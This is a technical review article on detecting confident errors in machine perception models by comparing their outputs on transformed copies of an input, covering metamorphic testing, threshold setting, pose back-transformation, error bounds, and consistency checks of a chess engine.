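# Self-consistency checks under transformation for detecting confident errors in machine perception

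## Confident errors and the idea of checking a model against itself

A perception model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that turns sensor data into a statement about the world. An image classifier labels a photograph, for example as "cat". A detector draws boxes around objects, a segmentation model labels every pixel, a depth model estimates the distance at each pixel, and a pose estimator estimates an object's position and orientation. Many of these models also output a confidence score, which is meant to indicate how much to trust the answer. A confident error is a wrong answer with a high score. Confident errors cause more trouble than other mistakes because a system that acts on high-scoring answers and sends low-scoring ones to a person will act on them.

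A transformation check looks for such errors without knowing the correct answer. It compares the model's output on an input with its output on a transformed copy, such as a mirrored photograph, after allowing for the known effect of the transformation.

### Where the confidence score comes from

Classifiers show the mechanics most plainly. For every class *j* the network computes a raw score *z*ⱼ, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

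*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

The class with the largest *p*ⱼ is the network's answer, and that *p*ⱼ is the maximum softmax probability, the usual confidence score. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits. If a photograph gets logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, the maximum softmax probability is 0.84 and the margin is 2. Both come from a single run of the network, so Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, expect any check that needs more computation to beat them.

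The softmax formula does not take the correct answer into account. Training raises the probability of the right class on the training images, but on any other image the score is whatever the learned weights produce, and the exponential pushes it towards the extremes. Raising the cat logit in the example from 4 to 6 increases the probability from 0.84 to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, traced high-confidence mistakes to this property. They fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the winning digit received a probability of 91% on average. The probabilities of the ten digits must sum to one, and there is no entry for "not a digit".

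The result was similar for ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier got about 5% of the test images wrong and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 80%.

The score is still useful for ranking, since right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiment the AUROC was 0.93, so the correct prediction had the higher probability in 93% of such pairs. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A classifier can therefore be far too confident overall and still rank its answers well. Confident errors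 appear in the remaining 7% of pairs, where the wrong prediction scores higher than the correct one.

### When the data change

Test images of this kind come from the same source as the training images, but the images a model receives in use often do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, caused for example by fog, snow or a failing sensor. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures and then used on people in winter clothes.

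A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low is protected against changes in the data only if those changes lower its confidence. Most research on such classifiers has not tested this, because it assumes that the data in use have the same distribution as the training data, as Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tests it on data that included cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data, and describes such classifiers under shift as "over-confidently wrong".

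Spacecraft navigation is an unusually clear example of this problem. Almost no labelled photographs exist of any particular satellite in orbit, so engineers train pose estimators on rendered images, and the first real pictures arrive during the mission. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) measures how reliable a model's uncertainty estimate remains after the change from rendered to real images. It uses SPEED+, a benchmark with about 60,000 synthetic images of a spacecraft and about 9,500 photographs of a physical mockup, some taken in soft, diffuse light and the others under a lamp that imitates direct sun. Distances and poses match across the sets, so the photographs are harder only because they look different. The renderer approximates the way foil and metal reflect light, and it misses the glints, hard shadows and saturated pixels.

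A pose estimator of this type has no softmax, so Dolgov used split conformal prediction to express its confidence as a region of orientations. The method measures the angle between the estimated and true orientations for each of 1,000 synthetic calibration images not used in training. It then sorts the angles from smallest to largest and takes the 901st as *q*, slightly more than 90% of the way up to correct for the finite sample. For any new image, the region consists of all orientations within *q* of the model's estimate and can be pictured as a cone around it. If new images are statistically similar to the calibration images, the region contains the true orientation at least 90% of the time on average.

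In the versions of the model whose last network stage Dolgov retrained on spacecraft images, *q* was between 0.46 and 0.58 radians, or roughly 26 to 33 degrees. The cones were designed to contain the true orientation in 90% of cases, and on fresh synthetic images they did so in 89–91%. On the photographs they contained it in only 21–38% of cases in diffuse light and 9–15% under the harsh lamp. For the model trained without brightness changes, blur and similar alterations to its images, restoring 90% under the lamp would require a cone of about 2.8 radians, which contains some 78% of all possible orientations and would be of little use to a navigator.

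Position estimates failed too. Dolgov built a similar region for them, a sphere around the estimated position. Under the lamp, the same model placed distant targets much too close, and its sphere contained the true position for only 0.1% of the farthest fifth of targets, compared with 58% of the nearest fifth.

These figures come from one deliberately simple estimator on one benchmark. Its average rotation error under the lamp was about 1.5 radians, compared with 2.2 for random guessing, and Dolgov presents it as a diagnostic baseline that should not be used in flight. The cone is also a cruder measure of confidence than a softmax score, because calibration fixes one width for all images and its width cannot increase for difficult ones. A better network would presumably make smaller errors, but that alone would not make its calibration carry over. When Dolgov adjusted the network's internal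 normalisation using unlabelled real photographs, the errors shrank, but coverage under the lamp rose only to 11–20%.

Dolgov did not test a transformation check, so the study does not establish whether one would have caught these errors. Some methods correct such regions using feedback on past errors, but a spacecraft in orbit has no true poses to provide that feedback, so a label-free test would be useful.

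### Transform, predict, undo, compare

We can often know how a correct answer must change when the input is transformed, even if we don't know the answer itself. For example, mirroring a photograph doesn't change whether it shows a cat or a truck, so the correct label must stay the same.

Let *x* be the input, *T* the transformation and *g*(*x*) the correct output. Invariance means the correct output stays the same, *g*(*Tx*) = *g*(*x*), as when a cat is still a cat after the image is tilted. Equivariance means the correct output changes in a known way, *g*(*Tx*) = *T′g*(*x*), where *T′* is the matching change to the output. For example, when the image is rotated, the box around the cat rotates with it. Some of the vision literature, including *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* (2012), uses the word covariance for equivariance. Both equations describe correct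 outputs, but a trained network's outputs may violate either one, and a transformation check tests whether they do so on a given image.

Take a photograph, 640 pixels wide, of a dog on a lawn, and a detector that draws boxes.

1. Transform. Mirror the photograph from left to right.
2. Predict. Run the detector on both versions. On the original it puts a "dog" box from column 100 to column 300, and on the mirrored copy from column 350 to column 540.
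3. Undo. Mirroring sends column *c* to column 640 − *c*, so the second box maps back to columns 100 to 290. This is the back-transformation, and it puts both answers in the same frame.
4. Compare. If the two boxes have the same top and bottom edges, they share 190 of the 200 columns that they cover between them. One minus that fraction gives a disagreement score of 0.05.

If the second box had mapped back to columns 500 to 600, the two boxes would not overlap and the score would be 1. Neither score requires a human to label the dog's position.

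A plain classifier's label has no position, so the transformation doesn't need to be undone before outputs are compared. *TriScore* (2026) describes a current version of this simpler check, which flips the image, separately crops it to the central 90%, and compares the class probabilities for each view with those for the original. The comparison is useful because it can distinguish between two images that the model classifies with the same confidence. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) chose two such photographs to illustrate their method, and only the misclassified one produced unstable outputs.

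Averaging and comparing both begin by running the model on several transformed copies of an input, a practice known as test-time augmentation. Averaging merges the outputs into a new prediction, in the hope that it will be more accurate. Comparing keeps the original prediction and gives it a score for consistency. Kalita and Singh describe consistency as the model's agreement with itself, as distinct from accuracy, which is agreement with the true label.

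### Origins in software testing

Programmers faced the problem of missing answers long before neural networks made it common. The usual way to test a program is to run it on an input and compare the result with the correct one. This requires a test oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and many programs have no practical oracle. For example, when a route planner returns a path through a large network, checking that the path is the shortest is about as hard as solving the problem again.

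*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed using known relations between outputs instead. For example, if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A. A tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again, and compare the two distances. If they differ, the program has a bug, and the tester can find this out without knowing the right distance. The test works because a faulty program will probably go wrong in a different way when it starts from the other end. It would miss a bug that lengthened both routes equally. The same limit applies to perception models. If a model makes the same mistake on an input and on its transformed copy, this shared error leaves the two outputs in agreement.

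Another of their examples starts from a correct answer. A search routine looks for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly finds it in sixth place. However, a bug makes the routine skip an entry each time it moves to the upper half of the list. Searching for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40, exposes the bug because the routine reports both as missing. Chen and his co-authors used the first result to create further tests, whereas most testers would have recorded a pass and stopped there. They intended the method for software already in use as well as software under development.

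Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied metamorphic relations to driving networks with DeepTest, a tool for testing models before they are deployed. They tested three networks from a public self-driving contest, which computed steering angles from camera images. DeepTest altered the images by changing brightness or contrast, blurring, shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating them slightly, or adding artificial rain and fog. None of these changes should change the steering angle much. A car can safely tolerate small differences, so requiring identical angles would have raised many false alarms, and the researchers loosened the relation. They flagged an altered image when the squared difference between the network's angle and the human driver's exceeded λ times the network's average squared error on the unaltered images.

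That relaxed rule requires the human driver's steering angle, so DeepTest, unlike the four-step check, depended on labels. With λ set to 5, it reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours, 130 of which the researchers judged to be false alarms after inspecting the images. A single network in artificial fog accounted for 4,112 of the cases. Raising the threshold to λ = 10 reduces the count for fog from 4,448 to 2,801 and the count for the simple alterations from 330 to 3. The researchers also had to exclude some transformations. Rotating a road scene by 30 degrees, for example, may change the correct steering angle, so a different output would not be evidence of an error. DeepTest remained an offline testing tool, and Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) later used metamorphic relations in *MARMOT* to monitor a vehicle as it drove.

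## How to build a check: choosing the transformation and comparing the outputs

The example of the dog on the lawn used one transformation and one kind of output. The same steps work for any model *f* and any set of K transformations *T*ᵢ, as long as we know how each transformation changes the correct answer.

1. Choose the transformations, and for each *T*ᵢ write down the matching change to the output, *T′*ᵢ.
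2. Run the model on the input *x* and on every transformed copy, which takes K + 1 predictions.
3. Back-transform the K extra predictions. Each becomes *ŷ*ᵢ = *T′*ᵢ⁻¹*f*(*T*ᵢ*x*), an answer in the frame of the original input.
4. Compute the disagreement between *f*(*x*) and each *ŷ*ᵢ, and combine the K numbers into one score, usually their mean or maximum.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ, which comes from held-out data.

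The mean can hide one large disagreement among several small ones. The maximum avoids this problem, but it tends to grow with K because each extra copy adds another chance of a large value. Anyone who changes the set of transformations therefore has to set τ again.

### Setting the threshold

Held-out data are images not used to train the model. A threshold set on training images would be too low, because a model tends to be unusually accurate and stable on them.

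An engineer who only wants to limit how often the alarm goes off doesn't need labels. The counting rule behind Dolgov's cones of orientations also works here. If the engineer scores 1,000 held-out images and sets τ to the 951st smallest score, then on average at most 5% of new images of the same kind will score above τ.

The engineer needs labels to measure how well the alarms identify errors. Labels also make it possible to apply the same rule to correct predictions only, which limits false alarms, or to search for the threshold that best separates correct predictions from errors. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) ran this search for a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina, testing a range of thresholds on 4 of the 20 training photographs, which had been held back for this purpose. Maganti kept the threshold with the highest F1 score, which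 is high only if the flagged pixels include most of the errors and few correct pixels. *ShiftGuard* (2026) limits the search to a grid of candidates fixed in advance and leaves the test images untouched until the classifier and the grid are final. If the threshold were tuned on the test images, its results on them would overstate how well it performs later.

Thresholds do not carry over to different data. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured the effect on SPEED+. Their method draws a disk around each predicted landmark on the spacecraft and collects all poses that fit the disks. A threshold controls the size of the disks. When they set the threshold on synthetic images, up to 43.5% of the real test images produced a set of poses that looked usable but excluded the true one. They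 then used an image-translation network to make the labelled synthetic images look like the real ones. Setting the threshold on the translated images cut these failures to at most 3.3%.

A disagreement threshold set on rendered images would probably raise too many alarms on images from orbit, because predictions on unfamiliar images tend to be less stable. Engineers could reset the threshold on unlabelled images from orbit, but the alarm would then go off for about 5% of images even if the model was wrong on half of them.

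### Comparing labels, maps and boxes

For a classifier, the simplest score counts label flips. Kalita and Singh call the share of copies that keep the original label "label stability". With six copies, this share can take only seven values, so many images tie. The change in the maximum softmax probability is a finer measure, but it can miss a flip. For example, if a classifier gives the original image 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, and gives one copy 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the top probability changes by 0.2. If it gives another copy 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for dog, the top probability stays the same, although the label has changed from cat to dog.

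Comparing the whole probability vectors avoids this. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the original probabilities *p*ⱼ and the copy's probabilities *q*ⱼ is

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

This divergence is zero when the vectors are identical. The flipped copy scores 0.83 and the other copy 0.09. Swapping *p* and *q* generally changes the value, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric. Bahat and Shakhnarovich considered both divergences. They also replaced the threshold with a small network that takes the raw class scores from every version of the image, sorted by the original's scores, and outputs the probability that the classifier is wrong. Training the network requires labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so this method is less simple than a threshold on one number.

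A segmentation network outputs a map, so we have to reverse the transformation on each copy's map before comparing the maps pixel by pixel. Maganti ran the retina network on six versions of each photograph: the original, two mirror images and the rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Maganti then transformed the maps back and computed the mean and variance of each pixel's six vessel probabilities.

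The mean of the six maps is a new prediction, and their variance is a disagreement score. Suppose one pixel has a probability of 0.5 in all six maps, and another has 0.9 in three maps and 0.1 in the other three. Both have a mean of 0.5, but their variances are 0 and 0.16. The network's prediction for the first pixel was uncertain at every orientation of the photograph, while its prediction for the second was confident but changed with the orientation.

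Maganti also tried multiplying the variance by one minus the confidence, where confidence rises from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at a probability of 0 or 1. If two pixels both have a variance of 0.05, one with a probability of 0.52 scores 0.048 and one with a probability of 0.92 scores 0.008. This score helps a reviewer who has time to check only a few doubtful pixels, but it is a poor choice for finding confident errors because it ranks them lower.

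Detectors output lists of boxes, and the lists from two runs may differ in length and order, so the check has to pair the boxes first. *Not All Labels Are Equal* (2021), a paper on choosing which images people should label next, pairs them by intersection over union, the fraction of shared area used for the two dog boxes. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities of each pair and takes the largest value in the image, so that many easy objects don't hide a difficult one. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) uses the overlap as the measure of agreement.

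Comparing only box overlap misses a label that changes from dog to cat while the box stays in place, and comparing only class probabilities misses a box that slides off the dog. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers both cases with a weighted sum of the variance in the box coordinates and the variance in the class scores. A check also needs a rule for unmatched boxes, such as when a detector finds a pedestrian in the original image but not in the mirrored copy. There is no pair to score, but the check should still report this instability. One simple rule is to count a missing box as an overlap of zero.

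### The pose of an object, worked through

A pose consists of a rotation matrix *R* and a translation vector *t*. Together they convert a point from the object's own coordinates to the camera's:

*X*_camera = *R* *X*_object + *t*

The camera's *X* axis points right, its *Y* axis down and its *Z* axis forward along the optical axis, which meets the image at the principal point. With a focal length of *f* pixels, a point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) appears *fX*/*Z* pixels to the right of the principal point and *fY*/*Z* pixels below it.

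Rotate the image by an angle θ about the principal point. A point with offset (*a*, *b*) moves to (*a* cos θ − *b* sin θ, *a* sin θ + *b* cos θ). Rotating *X* and *Y* by θ in space, with *Z* unchanged, would produce the same offsets. The rotated image is therefore exactly what the camera would record if the whole scene turned about the optical axis. Writing *R*z(θ) for that turn,

*X′*_camera = *R*z(θ)*X*_camera = *R*z(θ)*R* *X*_object + *R*z(θ)*t*

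and so the correct pose for the rotated image is *R′* = *R*z(θ)*R* and *t′* = *R*z(θ)*t*. *EfficientPose* (2020) uses these formulas to rotate training images together with their pose labels.

The result holds for objects of any shape and at any distance, but it requires square pixels and a rotation about the principal point, as Çetiner and Ekenel (2026) explain in *Yolo-Key-6D*. They note that more general distortions, such as shearing, match a change of pose only for objects that are flat or very far away. Enlarging the image only approximates bringing the object closer, because a real approach would also change the angle from which the camera views it. *EfficientPose* accepts this error to get more training data. In a check, the error would make the outputs disagree even if the model were perfect.

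To compare the two rotations, first undo the turn, which gives *R*z(−θ)*R̂*(*Tx*), where the hat marks a prediction. Then compute the geodesic angle between this matrix and *R̂*(*x*). For two rotations *A* and *B* it is

*d*(*A*, *B*) = arccos((trace(*A*ᵀ*B*) − 1) / 2)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The geodesic angle is the size of the single turn that takes one orientation to the other.

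Take a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels, an image of 640 by 640 pixels and the principal point in the middle. On the original image a network places a satellite at *t̂*(*x*) = (0.5, 0.2, 4.0) metres, turned by 30 degrees about the camera's vertical axis. With semicolons between the rows, the rotation is

*R̂*(*x*) = [0.87, 0, 0.50; 0, 1, 0; −0.50, 0, 0.87]

Now rotate the image by 90 degrees. The satellite's centre moves from 100 pixels right of the principal point and 40 below it to 40 pixels left and 100 below. For the copy the network returns

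*R̂*(*Tx*) = [0, −1, 0; 0.87, 0, −0.50; 0.50, 0, 0.87]

Multiplying by *R*z(−90°) gives [0.87, 0, −0.50; 0, 1, 0; 0.50, 0, 0.87], a 30-degree turn to the other side. The trace in the formula is 2, so the disagreement is arccos(0.5), or 60 degrees. At least one of the two answers must be badly wrong. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) reports a similar mistake on the nearly symmetric SPEED+ satellite, where a network sometimes mirrored the positions of the landmarks. If the network in this example had instead returned a pose that turned back to 26 degrees on the original side, the disagreement would have been 4 degrees.

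The translation works the same way. If *t̂*(*Tx*) is (−0.2, 0.5, 4.4), undoing the turn gives (0.5, 0.2, 4.4). The two runs agree on how far the satellite lies to the right of the optical axis and below it, but differ by 40 centimetres on its depth, the distance along that axis.

Without the back-transformation, the comparison is meaningless, because the raw rotations from a consistent network differ by 90 degrees here. A sign error is just as damaging and easier to make. With the vertical axis pointing down, a positive θ is a clockwise turn on the screen, but many image libraries measure angles anticlockwise. Undoing the turn in the wrong direction adds it a second time, so the compared rotations from a consistent network differ by 180 degrees on every image.

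Symmetric objects need a different measure. A plain tin can looks the same after any turn about its own axis, so two predictions that differ by 90 degrees about that axis may both be right. Pose researchers already handle this when they compare predictions with true poses. They place the object's 3D model in both poses and average the distance from each point on one copy to the nearest point on the other. The same average, computed between two predictions, gives their disagreement in metres. It reflects both rotation and translation, and is practically zero when the predictions differ only by a turn about the can's axis.

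### Rotating a crop

Many pose systems first find the object, cut out a square around it and resize the square for the network. It is then convenient to rotate the crop about its own centre, but that centre is generally not the principal point, so the formulas above no longer hold. Rotating about another point is the same as rotating about the principal point and then shifting the image sideways. No movement of the object reproduces that shift exactly, because an object that moves sideways also shows the camera slightly more of one side.

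The error can be large. In the example camera, a crop centred 200 pixels from the principal point lies 14 degrees off the optical axis. Rotating the crop by 90 degrees corresponds roughly to turning the object about the line of sight through the crop's centre. Undoing that turn with *R*z(−90°), a rotation about the optical axis, leaves about 20 degrees of disagreement even if the network has made no mistake.

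Keypoints avoid the problem because positions in an image are easy to map back exactly, whatever the centre of rotation. A keypoint network outputs the image positions of a fixed set of landmarks, 11 of them for the SPEED+ satellite. A Perspective-n-Point solver then finds the pose that projects the known 3D landmarks onto those positions. Say the crop's centre is at column 520 and row 320, and the network places an antenna tip 40 pixels to the right of it and 20 above. In the crop rotated 90 degrees clockwise, a consistent answer would be 20 pixels right of the centre and 40 below, but the network places the tip 22 pixels left and 41 above. Rotating that position back about the crop's centre gives column 479 and row 342, 91 pixels from the tip's position in the first run.

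The check should rotate the keypoints back, undo the resizing, and add the crop's position in the full image, in that order, before solving for the pose. *GigaPose* (2023), another pose method that works on processed crops, also has to account for scaling, cropping and padding before it can recover an object's position. If a network outputs a pose directly, without keypoints, it is safer to rotate the full image about the principal point and cut a new crop from the result.

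Church and Nikolian rotated each crop by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, rotated the keypoint maps back and averaged them before solving for a single pose. A check on the same four runs would keep the maps separate, solve for a pose from each and measure the angles between the four poses. Averaging can erase the evidence of a conflict. In the worked example, averaging the two orientations, 30 degrees to one side and 30 degrees to the other, gives a satellite that faces the camera squarely, an orientation neither run produced.

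### Valid and informative transformations

A check that assumes invariance will raise a false alarm if the transformation changes the correct answer. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a digit classifier that answers "6" and then "9" has made no mistake. Mirroring turns a "b" into a "d", and removing the colour from an image of a traffic light can make it impossible to tell which signal is lit. Mirroring is also unsuitable for most pose estimation, because the mirror image of an asymmetric object matches no pose of the real one.

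Kalita and Singh tested whether their mild alterations preserved each image's class. They gave 360 altered and 60 unaltered images, without the original labels, to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The model assigned all 420 to their original classes.

A transformation can preserve the answer and still be uninformative. Cars in an upside-down street are still cars, but almost every street in the training data is upright. A detector may find the cars in the original and miss them in the inverted copy, which would raise an alarm only because the copy is unusual. A mirrored street is also unusual because its traffic is on the wrong side. Small tilts are safer in such scenes, and *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2022) keeps its rotations within 15 degrees. Large rotations are better suited to retinal vessels, cells under a microscope and satellites in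 orbit, which have no fixed "up".

Rotation also damages the image. Turning a square picture by 15 degrees on a canvas of the same size pushes about 10% of the picture out of view and leaves an equal area at the corners blank, usually filled with black. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* compares only the region that both versions share. This removes the missing parts from the score, but the black triangles are still part of the network's input and may affect its output in the shared region.

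Interpolation causes further damage. After most rotations the new pixels fall between the old ones, and software fills them in by blending neighbours. A pixel halfway between black and white turns grey, and a vessel one pixel wide blurs into its surroundings. Copying the nearest pixel avoids the blending but makes edges jagged, and it can cancel a small rotation. Kalita and Singh found that a 2-degree rotation left their 28-by-28-pixel retinal scans unchanged. Even at the corners, this rotation moves a pixel less than half a pixel horizontally or vertically, so the nearest old pixel is always the one already there. Because the two inputs are identical, the two predictions must agree.

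On a square grid, rotating an image by a multiple of 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto a pixel position, so there is nothing to blend and no corner to fill. A quarter turn swaps the width and height of a rectangular image, which must then be padded or cropped if the network has a fixed input size.

Unlike the mostly geometric transformations described so far, photometric transformations change brightness, contrast, colour or sharpness without moving pixels. Boxes, masks and poses should stay the same, so the check needs no back-transformation. This is why *Cumulative Consensus Score* can compare boxes directly across copies with altered weather. Photometric changes also work in scenes with a fixed "up". They test whether an answer depends on lighting or texture, while rotations test whether it depends on orientation, and a model may be stable under one but not the other. Bahat and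 Shakhnarovich used both kinds, combining a mirror image with a slight horizontal blur, a grey-scale copy, a contrast increase and a brightness correction.

### The cost in computing time

Adding one transformed copy doubles the number of runs, and adding rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees quadruples it. Measured time can grow faster than the number of runs. Kalita and Singh's seven runs took 7.9 to 15.2 times as long as one, depending on the network. Maganti's six versions took 0.86 seconds per image, about 11 times the 0.08 seconds for a single run. Preparing the copies and processing the extra outputs presumably explain part of the difference.

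Sending all versions through the network together, called batching, can shorten the delay. Because the versions are independent, a graphics processor with idle capacity can work on several at once. Batching does not reduce the amount of arithmetic, however, and a large network may leave no capacity idle. On the embedded computer that Church and Nikolian tested, for example, a batch of four versions took 3.75 times as long as one.

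A check that uses the maximum disagreement can also run the copies one at a time and stop at the first disagreement above τ. This gives up batching and saves no computation on images that pass, which are usually the majority. Running the check only when the system is about to act on an output saves more.

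## What agreement and disagreement prove

If a classifier labels a photograph "cat" and the mirrored copy "dog", at least one of the labels is wrong, and we know this without looking at the photograph. If the classifier answers "cat" both times, the animal may still be a dog. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for two experts who take the same test. They cannot both have a perfect score if their answers differ anywhere, but if all their answers match, they may have got everything right, everything wrong or anything in between.

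The same asymmetry applies to the metamorphic relations used in software testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a correct program must satisfy these relations, but Ayerdi and colleagues warn that satisfying them does not guarantee correct behaviour.

### How much error a disagreement proves

For poses, depths and other measurable outputs, the size of the disagreement also tells us how large the errors must be. Let *d* be a distance between outputs and *r* the distance between the original prediction *f*(*x*) and the back-transformed one *ŷ*. Let *e*₀ and *e*₁ be their distances from the correct answer *g*(*x*). By the triangle inequality, a detour through the correct answer cannot be shorter than the direct route:

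*r* = *d*(*f*(*x*), *ŷ*) ≤ *d*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) + *d*(*g*(*x*), *ŷ*) = *e*₀ + *e*₁

If two predictions of the same quantity differ by *r*, their errors must add up to at least *r*, so at least one prediction is off by *r*/2 or more. This derivation uses only the triangle inequality and does not come from a published paper.

In the satellite example, the two orientations differed by 60 degrees, so at least one was off by 30 degrees or more. If the satellite faced the camera squarely, both were off by 30 degrees. If the original prediction was right, the other was off by 60.

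If a model's label for an image changes under a transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, at least one of the two labels is wrong. If 120 of 1,000 labels change when the images are mirrored, the two runs contain at least 120 errors between them, so one run must have mislabeled at least 60 images.

Corrada-Emmanuel showed that even less information can prove an error. Two graders, one of them the language model GPT-4, had compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chosen a winner or a tie for each. Using only the number of times each grader gave each verdict, Corrada-Emmanuel proved that at least one grader was at most about 46% accurate on at least one type of verdict. The bound was correct but loose, since GPT-4 had recognised only about 14% of the ties.

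The *r*/2 bound requires a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the geodesic angle between two rotations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not obey it. A large divergence can still trigger an alarm, but half its value is not a guaranteed minimum error.

The transformation must also be valid. If it moves the correct answer by up to δ and the back-transformation does not undo that shift, the guaranteed error shrinks to (*r* − δ)/2. For example, rotating an off-centre crop caused about 20 degrees of disagreement even for a perfect network. A measured disagreement of 24 degrees on such a crop would prove only that the error is at least 2 degrees.

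Disagreement does not prove an error when a question has several right answers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 62% of 967 manually inspected violations were real faults. Some of the false alarms came from a task in which the model names the relation between two things. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that gives each answer in turn has made no mistake. A task with three fixed answers, only one of them correct, had no false alarms of this kind. The same problem arises in perception with the tin can that looks the same from every side.

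### When only the copy is wrong

A disagreement does not show which prediction is wrong. Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be right about the original image and wrong only about the transformed copy. They still treat the disagreement as a warning, because the copy closely resembles the original and a reliable network should handle both. They limit this argument to copies that the network could plausibly encounter in its working environment.

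A transformed input can be physically valid but unlike the training data. In *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict the next step of a physical simulation. In one data set, cold, dense gas slides past hot, thin gas. The equations do not distinguish left from right, but the gas in the training examples moved mainly in one direction, and the trained network did not respect the symmetry. A disagreement between its predictions for an input and the mirrored copy would prove that at least one was wrong, probably the one for the mirrored copy.

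Testing more rotated copies of an image does not necessarily show which estimates are wrong. Suppose a pose network estimates an object's orientation at each of the four quarter turns. After correcting for the rotations, three estimates are within 4 degrees of one another and the fourth is 60 degrees from each of them. Either the fourth is off by at least 30 degrees or all three of the others are. A majority vote would favour the three, but the network may have made the same mistake each time.

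### Chess positions under board symmetries

Chess engines are a good test of the method because the best ones play better than any human, so no human can reliably check their evaluations. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, from the viewpoint of the player to move.

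The orientation of the board matters in ordinary chess because pawns move only forwards and castling depends on where the king and rook started. Without pawns or castling, rotating the board by a quarter turn or mirroring it leaves the game unchanged. The researchers generated 200,000 random positions without either, applied seven board symmetries to each and recorded the largest change in the engine's score. The score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In each of the roughly 180 positions in the last group, at least one of the compared scores must have been wrong by more than 0.25. In the most striking examples they show, rotating or mirroring the position changed the player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%.

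Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so the researchers ran another check on 400,000 positions from a database of real games. They swapped White's and Black's pieces and switched whose turn it was, which leaves the prospects of the player to move unchanged. Only 0.4% of the scores changed by more than 0.05, and fewer than 0.01% by more than 0.5. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures, but only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

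Fluri and colleagues describe their approach as favouring soundness over completeness, meaning that every violation reveals a real mistake but the check may miss many. For example, if the engine overrates a position by 0.5 in every orientation, its scores agree and the check misses the error.

### Why a shared error leaves no trace

For outputs such as positions or depths, the original prediction is *g*(*x*) + ε₀ and the back-transformed one is *g*(*x*) + ε₁, where *g*(*x*) is the correct answer and ε₀ and ε₁ are signed errors. Their difference is ε₀ − ε₁. The correct answer cancels, so the check needs no labels, but any error common to both predictions also cancels, so the check cannot detect it.

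A depth estimate shows how much this can hide. Rotating the image about the principal point does not change an object's depth along the optical axis. Suppose that the true depth is 5.0 metres and that a network returns 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 metres for the four quarter turns. The average is 4.0, exactly one metre too short. The mean squared error of the four predictions splits into two parts:

1.02 = 1.00 + 0.02

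The 1.00 is the squared error of the average, and the 0.02 is the variance of the predictions around that average. A consistency check measures only the variance, so it misses 98% of the squared error here. Averaging the four predictions removes the same 0.02 but leaves the one-metre error.

The same split holds for whole models. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) proves that any model is the sum of a part that respects the symmetry and a part that averages to zero over the transformations. As a consequence, according to Zhou and colleagues, averaging a model over the transformations lowers its expected squared error by exactly the size of the part that breaks the symmetry. The result requires that any two transformations applied in succession give another member of the set, as the four quarter turns do. The correct answer must also be equivariant, and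 all versions of an input must be equally common in the data.

A model that averages its predictions over a set of transformations is exactly equivariant under them, so checking it with those transformations is useless. Church and Nikolian, for example, average satellite keypoints over four rotations of a crop. If we turned the crop by 90 degrees and repeated the procedure, the network would receive the same four images in a different order, and the average would be the same.

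### Models that always agree with themselves

A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly invariant, so it passes every check that expects the label to stay the same, even when the pictures show dogs. Equivariant networks are a practical example of the same problem. Their designers build a symmetry into the architecture, so such a network passes the corresponding check whether its output is right or wrong.

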